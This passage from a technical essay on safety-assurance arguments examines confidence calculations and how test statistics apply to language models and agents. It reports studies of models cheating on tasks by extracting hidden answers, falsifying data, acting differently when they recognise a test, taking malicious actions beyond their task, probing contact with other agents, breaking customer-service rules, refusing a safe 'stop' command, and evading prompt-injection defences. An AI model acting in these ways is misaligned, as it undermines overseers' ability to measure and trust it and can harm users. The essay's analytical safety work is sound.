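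Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, address that last problem. They object that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to ensure that an argument covers everything relevant, and list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among its other unsolved problems. They divide development into requirements, verification and the time after deployment. In each phase, they go through six factors from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "people", a reviewer of the stop-sign argument would ask who labelled the images. Going through the list makes an omission less likely, but nobody can show that it reveals every defeater.

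### Two sub-claims at 0.95

Another approach is for the assessor to give each claim a subjective probability of being true, then use these probabilities to calculate confidence in the top claim. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the test images are representative, 95% sure that the labels are correct, and certain of everything else. The top claim depends on both, so if errors in the two judgements are independent, confidence in it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

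The result is different if the sub-claims are alternatives. For example, two teams might each have checked the labels by a different method, and either check would be enough if it worked. The top claim then fails only if both checks failed.

| How the errors are related | Both sub-claims needed | Either sub-claim enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9025 | 0.9975 |
| Always occur together | 0.95 | 0.95 |
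| Never occur together | 0.90 | 1 |

Independence hardly matters when both sub-claims are needed, but when either is enough, it reduces the doubt from 5% to 0.25%. An assessor should therefore check independence most carefully where either of two lines of evidence is supposed to be enough on its own.

Confidence in an argument falls quickly as the number of necessary claims grows. With 20 claims at 0.95 each, it is 0.36 if the errors are independent and zero in the worst case. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer do so for general use, because the resulting confidence in the top claim is always very low. A low figure may still be right. If an argument needs all 20 claims and each has an independent 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, at least one of them probably is.

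One of their examples comes from an argument that a dangerous AI function will be taken offline within a week. Its assessors were 48% confident that monitoring would detect a new kind of attack in time, 81% that the safety argument would then be revised in time, and 56% that the system would then be removed in time. Multiplying these gives 22%, while the worst-case rule gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby now consider 22% correct, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

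Doubt about the argument also affects the failure probability that an assessor should expect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P · R₁ + (1 − P) · R₂,

where P is the confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is correct and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses one sign in 1,000 if the argument is correct and one in 50 if it isn't. With P at 0.90, the expected failure probability is 0.0029, above the accepted bound of 0.002. P would have to be about 0.95. Raising the confidence level of the test from 0.9999 to 0.99999 would make almost no difference.

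The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* suggests making a weaker claim to gain more confidence in it. Someone who is 90% confident that a system reaches safety integrity level 3 might be 99% confident that it exceeds level 2. Similarly, a team could be more confident that its detector misses at most one sign in 50 than that it misses at most one in 500. But if the team relied on the weaker claim, the rest of the car would have to handle up to ten times as many misses.

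### Counterexamples to quantified confidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another. Six used subjective logic or related theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for such changes.

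In one counterexample, an argument covers 21 hazards and the method rates the support for its top claim at 0.801. Graydon and Holloway replaced the favourable evidence for one hazard with evidence that counted strongly against its control. The rating fell only to 0.765, which the method still treats as acceptable, although any engineer would want to investigate. When they then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the rating dropped to 0.079, even though neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

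Another method calculates confidence that a system is safe partly from confidence that its list of hazards is complete. Cutting confidence in the list from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. A third method uses a questionnaire about the people who compile and check the hazard log. Two incompetent engineers could get top marks if they worked independently and attended the workshops, because one question is only about whether information about their competence exists.

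Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers these methods need. One method needs nine probabilities for every step of reasoning, or 9,000 for an argument with 1,000 steps. Few of the methods specify how much confidence is enough to put a system into service. Graydon and Holloway conclude that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them for that decision. Their counterexamples show that the methods can fail badly, but not how often. They accept that an imperfect method could still beat the alternatives on average, and leave it to the method's supporters to show that it does.

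### The reply from Assurance 2.0

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tries out Assurance 2.0, notes that the method's inventors expected these criticisms not to apply to it. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby answered the criticisms in detail. Their main reply is that they calculate confidence only after people have dealt with the defeaters and judged the argument logically sound. If the evidence on one of 21 hazards is unfavourable, the review stops before an average could hide it.

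They also multiply confidence in the top claim by confidence in the conditions that make the inference valid, such as a complete list of hazards. If that confidence is 0.1%, the top claim gets 0.09% instead of 86.4%. (They misquote the 0.1% as 0.01%, which doesn't affect the point.)

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply on splitting hazards is weaker. If two sub-claims have confidences of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived because dividing the same evidence among ten claims would lower the confidence in each, but it need not if the evidence covers all ten equally well. Their own formula contains a better answer, which is to weight each claim by its share of the risk. The ten smaller claims then share the original's weight, and the average stays at 72.5%.

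But a weighted average does not always give the probability that the top claim is true. In one of their examples, three groups of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The average is 90.5%. If the top claim is that the system controls all the hazards, its probability can't exceed 80%, the confidence for the weakest group. The 90.5% is the probability that the system will cope with a single hazardous event drawn at random, with each group's chance of being drawn equal to its share of the risk.

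Their treatment of alternatives is also flawed. In another example, testing alone gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated code analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if their errors are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by a 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%. Adding favourable evidence has therefore lowered the confidence below what testing gives alone. If the independence assumption fails, the assessor can still rely on the 95% from testing, which would make the overall figure about 99%.

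The reply avoids the most absurd results because people decide which claims are acceptable before any calculation starts. A confidence of 0.1% clearly rules a claim out, but it is less clear what a reviewer should do with the claim at 50% in the splitting example.

The numbers are easier to defend as a way of finding weak points. Bloomfield and Rushby built a small Bayesian network for software testing that includes the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. For the stop-sign detector, the labels are the oracle. With invented probabilities, an incorrect program passed its tests 33% of the time, mainly because the oracle was poor. This fell to 13% when they required a specification that testers could easily check outputs against. Neither figure is credible as an estimate, but a team that did this exercise would know to examine its labels before paying for more test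 images.

Bloomfield and colleagues also describe a way to combine the two approaches. An assessor starts with the confidence from a statistical test and lowers it to reflect the further doubt each defeater adds. Bloomfield and colleagues call the rules for doing this a research topic. In many cases the assessor would instead reduce the defeaters until they no longer seem significant, and leave the original confidence unchanged.

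### How well reviewers judge arguments

Both approaches depend on reviewers noticing what is wrong, and there is little evidence on how well they do so. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students, in three groups, rated the strength of steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same conclusion twice, their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. Their answers differed from the results of the researchers' formula by 0.7 to 1.1 points, which is about as much. However, the researchers had used the same ratings to set up the formula, and agreement between the formula and the students doesn't show that either was right.

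Nair and colleagues asked 21 safety experts whether a method for rating evidence would lead to more accurate assessments. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. The experts had watched a presentation of the method, so their answers show what they expected of it rather than how accurate their assessments were.

Neither study counted how many known flaws reviewers found or missed, and neither measured confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a view one already holds. Ayoub and colleagues, who invented another of the 12 methods, ask reviewers to give separate ratings for how sufficient and how insufficient the evidence is. They hope this will counteract the bias, but offer only "preliminary experience" as support.

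These missing figures determine how much an approval should raise confidence in an argument. Suppose 80% of the arguments submitted are sound, and reviewers approve 95% of the sound ones. If they also approve 60% of the flawed ones, an approved argument has an 86% chance of being sound, only slightly above the 80% before review. If they approve only 10% of the flawed ones, the chance is 97%. An experiment could measure how often reviewers miss flaws by planting mistakes in arguments, such as SMIRK's wrong limit or a missing claim about independence, and counting how many reviewers find them.

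Graydon and Holloway propose related tests for the numerical methods. Different people should get similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should score about equally, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. The last test is the most important. It is also the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their arguments confidential.

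### What certifiers have to know

Judging an argument is harder for a certifier than applying a checklist. A checklist may include whether the developers tested the component on separate data, which the certifier can confirm from a document. To judge the stop-sign argument, the certifier has to notice that it lacks a claim about independence and know enough statistics to see why this matters. Other doubts require knowledge of machine learning, labelling or German roads, and one person is unlikely to have all of this knowledge.

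Checklists also have drawbacks. In the 1970s, a British committee on workplace safety found that detailed rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Graydon and Holloway trace Britain's use of safety arguments to these findings.

In a 2022 article for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, Adler and Kläs recommend making knowledge about these arguments available to everyone involved. They also want regulators to set requirements mainly for the top-level claims, because a detailed requirement may not belong in a valid argument for a particular product. This gives developers more freedom, but certifiers must then decide for each product whether the lower-level claims are the right ones.

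## Language models and agents as components

A large language model is a network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers sell them for general use. Many work as agents, which carry out a task in several steps and act through tools such as a database or a web browser. A language model that can contribute to harm is a machine learning component like the stop-sign detector, and the binomial calculation is the same for both. But the calculation gives a valid bound only under certain conditions, most of which are in doubt for a general-purpose model.

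### Scope, operational profile and failure

A detector's operating conditions can be roughly specified as "public streets in Germany", but those of a general assistant would include anything a person can type. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Its behaviour also depends strongly on the prompt, the documents it receives and the tools it can use. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) add that a car maker who buys such a model has no control over its training data, yet has to argue that it is safe in one particular vehicle.

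The operational profile is easier to determine than the scope, because a provider can draw a random sample from its logs. But the sample describes past use, and people ask for new things as soon as a model can do them. Some users also choose their inputs to make the model fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, gives two results for malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. In OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 99.79% of the attacks. On 1,810 selected attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. Neither figure is the probability of failure in use, which depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try.

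The definition of a failure is also often disputed. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that its measurement of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The score depends on whether testers count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it.

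Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, re-examined 456 recorded runs of an agent that handles customer service for a phone company. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 runs, or 51%. Huang then added a check of 19 written rules, a check that the agent's actions agreed with what it had read, and a monitor trained to predict failures. Together with the original scoring, these flagged 407 runs, or 89%. In one run, the agent broke the rules by restoring a phone line after reading that the line's contract had ended. The run still received a perfect score because the benchmark checked only that the agent finally handed the customer over to a person, as it was supposed to.

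### Independent trials and a fixed model

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. The definition of the failure probability as Σ w(x) · P(x) still works if w(x) is the probability of failure on input x instead of 0 or 1. Repeating one request a thousand times gives a precise estimate of w for that request but almost no information about w for other requests.

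Testers who treat repeated attempts at the same task as independent can get an upper bound on the failure rate that is too low. Huang's data contain an example. The agent made four attempts at each of 114 tasks and never broke the rule of making at most one tool call per message. If all 456 runs were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66% at 95% confidence. With the tasks as the independent units, the bound is 2.6%.

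Agents can also make their trials dependent by contacting one another. In difficult hacking tests, 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs contained speculation about other agents and whether they could be reached. For GPT-6 Astra the share was under 4%, and OpenAI counted what was arguably an attempt at contact in 0.2% of runs. If one agent finds a way around a restriction and passes it on, a thousand failures may count as only one independent event.

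Huang counts a system with a new model, prompt or set of tools as a new deployment, to which the old evidence doesn't automatically transfer. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed 75 days later. Rerunning an automated test at that pace is affordable. The greater difficulty, which Lee and colleagues describe, is that a vendor may update a model without telling the companies that have built it into their products.

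### Models that recognise a test

A tester can safely assume that the stop-sign detector treats a test image as it would treat the same image on the road, because the detector's answer depends only on the image. A language model's answer also depends only on its input (and on chance), but a test often contains clues that it is a test, such as an impossible task or a tool that gives implausible replies. If these clues change the model's behaviour, the test measures that behaviour under conditions that rarely occur in use.

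The ability to recognise such signs is called evaluation awareness. Researchers mostly measure it by searching the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. OpenAI did this in a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It had GPT-6 Astra regenerate the final turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the replies from tools. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the genuine version out of two, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

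Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra separately in six artificial environments.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the written reasoning showed evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding traffic | Several | 0.76% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
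| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

The 0.76% is an imperfect baseline because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model so often showed awareness of being evaluated and the testing had lasted only three days.

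A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects a grade, or carelessly because it concludes that nothing is real. Britain's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises without telling it whether the internet was off limits. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions outside its task, such as trying to get harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when its environment really is simulated, it is safer in use than in the test. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated.

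More test cases don't help if a model fails less often when it detects a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never fails when it detects a test and otherwise fails on 0.25% of requests. It detects half of the test cases and almost never misclassifies a real request as a test. Its failure probability in use is then about 0.0025, above an accepted bound of 0.002, but its failure probability in the test is only 0.00125. With 100,000 test cases and 149 permitted failures, it has about a 98% chance of passing. With a million cases and 1,835 permitted failures, it is practically certain to pass, because the larger test gives a more precise estimate of the failure probability in the test, not in use.

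If a model can recognise a test and behave differently, the test data may be unrepresentative, which is a familiar problem in machine learning. Testers can't list every feature that might reveal a test, and a better model may notice some that they miss. They can, however, exclude runs in which the model mentioned a test. When OpenAI compared only tasks where neither model had done so, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This is decent evidence that the newer model is better, but it doesn't supply a bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the remaining tasks may be easier.

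Observing the model in real use avoids the problem. OpenAI now runs a monitor over all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, so it could count failures under the true operational profile. But it would count only the failures that the monitor catches, and only after they have happened.

### A million requests a day

In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged 34 of the 54,218 tasks (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. If the tasks were independent and each flag were a true failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99.99% confidence would be about 0.11%, so the model would meet the stop-sign detector's bound of 0.2%.

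The expected number of failures per day is the number of requests multiplied by the failure probability:

1,000,000 × 0.00063 ≈ 630.

The expected number of failures a day is about 1,100 at the upper bound and 2,000 at the accepted bound. These averages hold even if failures come in clusters, although the number on a given day may then be far from the average. To expect no more than one failure a day, the provider would need a bound of 10⁻⁶, which takes about 9.2 million independent test cases without a failure.

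A fleet of 200,000 cars that each pass five stop signs a day passes a million signs in total, and a bound of 0.002 on the miss rate allows the detectors to miss 2,000 of them. In the fault tree that justified this bound, the cars also have a digital map that is missing only one sign in 200, so they lack information about only ten of those 2,000 signs. An assistant that took a million actions a day with the same error rate and no such backup would make all 2,000 errors. The bound has to be derived from the system around the component, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what systems its customers will build around it.

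The tasks came from OpenAI's employees, and the company considers the results most useful as a signal about risk inside OpenAI. It doesn't present the 0.063% figure as a failure probability for customers.

### Language models that take driving instructions

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examined proposals to let language models turn spoken requests into driving commands. ISO/PAS 8800 has a few short passages on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and with what people intend the system to do. Feakins and colleagues matched the methods it suggests with what exists for language models:

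| Method in ISO/PAS 8800 | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Tests for harmful abilities in general, or for problems in the vehicle |
| Ethical framework | Published frameworks for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable |
| Value specification | Written instructions that accompany every request |
| Reward modelling | Further training based on ratings of the model's answers |
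| Robustness testing | Testing how stable the answers are on a well-defined task |

Further training is expensive and mostly controlled by the model's developer. A car maker can easily write instructions, but how well they work in a vehicle is unknown until they are tested there. None of the five methods leads to a permitted failure probability.

Feakins and colleagues then attempt a safety argument for one hazard, delayed steering. The argument has one branch for value misalignment and one for slow responses. The first branch covers choosing a model, evaluating it and adding safeguards. They mark that branch as incomplete, partly because it is unclear how a safety monitor for such a model would work.

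The researchers collected evidence with Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one model transcribes the driver's speech and a language model selects a script that controls the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to each of four language models, the newest from around the end of 2025. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request, while the other three models stopped the vehicle. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to action, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres. The slowest response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds, during which a car at the same speed travels almost 1.5 kilometres.

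The experiment shows only that these failures can happen, as intended. Even if a model handled 30 randomly chosen commands without failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 9.5% at a confidence level of 0.95. The experiment also lacked a clear test for failure. It compared the models with a simple keyword rule, and they agreed with it on 57% to 70% of commands. However, the rule responds to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, as did all four models. Response time is the exception, because it can be measured against a deadline. For that branch of the argument, the usual statistics would work on a representative set of commands.

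*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* covers a more ambitious design, SimLingo, a single model that receives camera images and instructions in ordinary language and drives a simulated car. The paper offers two reusable argument structures, one to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to show that it accepts safe ones. Each divides its claim by driving situation, such as overtaking, reversing or waiting at an intersection, because an instruction to accelerate that is harmless on an empty road may be deadly at an intersection.

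Both claims are necessary, since a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first. To support the second, the paper extends the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. It doesn't rate their risk, on the grounds that they are not hazardous. The refusal in Talk2Drive suggests that this is a mistake, because "Stop here please" is normally a safe instruction and a car that ignores it may hit someone.

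The argument for SimLingo applies only in the simulator, and the paper gives no accepted bound for either kind of error. It leaves ambiguous instructions, deliberately deceptive instructions, and conflicts between language and camera image to future work. These are probably the cases that matter most for a car that takes free-text instructions.

### What an agent's records can establish

Lee and colleagues propose building blocks for safety arguments about AI systems in general. The types of claim differ in what has to be shown. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, and a marginal claim is that it is at least as safe as something else, such as its previous version. A constrained claim holds only under stated conditions, for example that the text comes from internal sources and the users are authorised employees. A capability-limited claim rests on what the system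 can't do, such as send commands to industrial equipment. Developers combine these claims with types of argument and evidence, and for each finished argument they have to state its thresholds, its standards for evidence and the changes that require a new review.

Marginal claims are attractive when nobody can determine the correct answer. But Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 papers and often found comparisons with a baseline whose safety nobody had established. Small losses can also add up. If a new version counts as equally safe when its failure rate is up to 10% higher than the last version's, eight updates can more than double the failure rate.

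Some of the proposal's examples are weak in the same way. In one, an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. The example omits what the score measures and how uncertain it is, so an assessor couldn't use the score to confirm an accepted bound.

Huang is stricter about what evidence can support. An exact claim covers every possible run of a system under stated assumptions. A suite claim covers only a named set of recorded runs. A risk bound limits the probability of a violation, at a stated confidence, for a specified distribution of runs. For the phone company's agent, seven of 20 rules had no violations. This establishes seven suite claims but no risk bound for a real phone company, because benchmark tasks with simulated customers aren't evidence of what real customers would ask.

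Nor does a low rate of bad outcomes limit the rate of broken rules. If F is a failure according to the benchmark and V a violation of the rules, then

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(V without F),

and the benchmark can't measure the last term. The agent restored a line with an ended contract in 30 of the 32 runs where the question arose, and the benchmark passed 22 of these.

An exact claim is possible if a separate program, called a gate, checks every tool call before it takes effect. In a replay, a gate for this rule rejected all 30 forbidden calls. If every call goes through the gate and the gate has the full record, the agent can't break the rule, however the language model behaves. The gate can't protect against errors in the record, or make the agent take a required action, such as running a diagnostic after a repair. Nobody has tested what this agent does after a refusal.

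The agent used a model from February 2025, so the violation rates are out of date, but the distinctions between the claims don't depend on those rates.

### Narrowing the use, or arguing without a number

One response is to narrow the use until the conditions hold. A car maker could restrict a language model to choosing one of ten scripts in reply to a spoken command. It could record commands from drivers in ordinary traffic, have people label the right script for each, use one command per driver and keep a fixed copy of the model in the car. Real recordings would contain few signs that the model was being tested. The car maker could then measure the failure probability as well as it could for the stop-sign detector, with the same number of tests. However, the language model would lose most of the flexibility that made it attractive, and a much smaller model might do the same job faster.

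The alternative is to argue without a failure probability, as developers of general-purpose models already do for the gravest risks. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", having become less certain after reports of how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. No feasible test could count such catastrophes, and a precise figure from a test that the model may have recognised as a test would be worse than an honest judgement in words. But an assessor can't compare "low" with an accepted bound, and two readers may understand it differently.

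If a fault tree assigns the component a share of the permitted risk, a verbal argument is not enough. The developers have to narrow the use or put a conventional safeguard around the model, as with the monitor for the battery estimator, and base the argument mainly on the safeguard. A general assistant has no such share. The firmest claims available for it are about what it can't do, because engineers can verify a gate on its actions by ordinary means. But a gate stops only the actions that someone thought to forbid. Huang gives the example of someone trying to mislead an agent by selecting which true facts it receives. All the checks pass, because every fact is correct and every action follows the rules.
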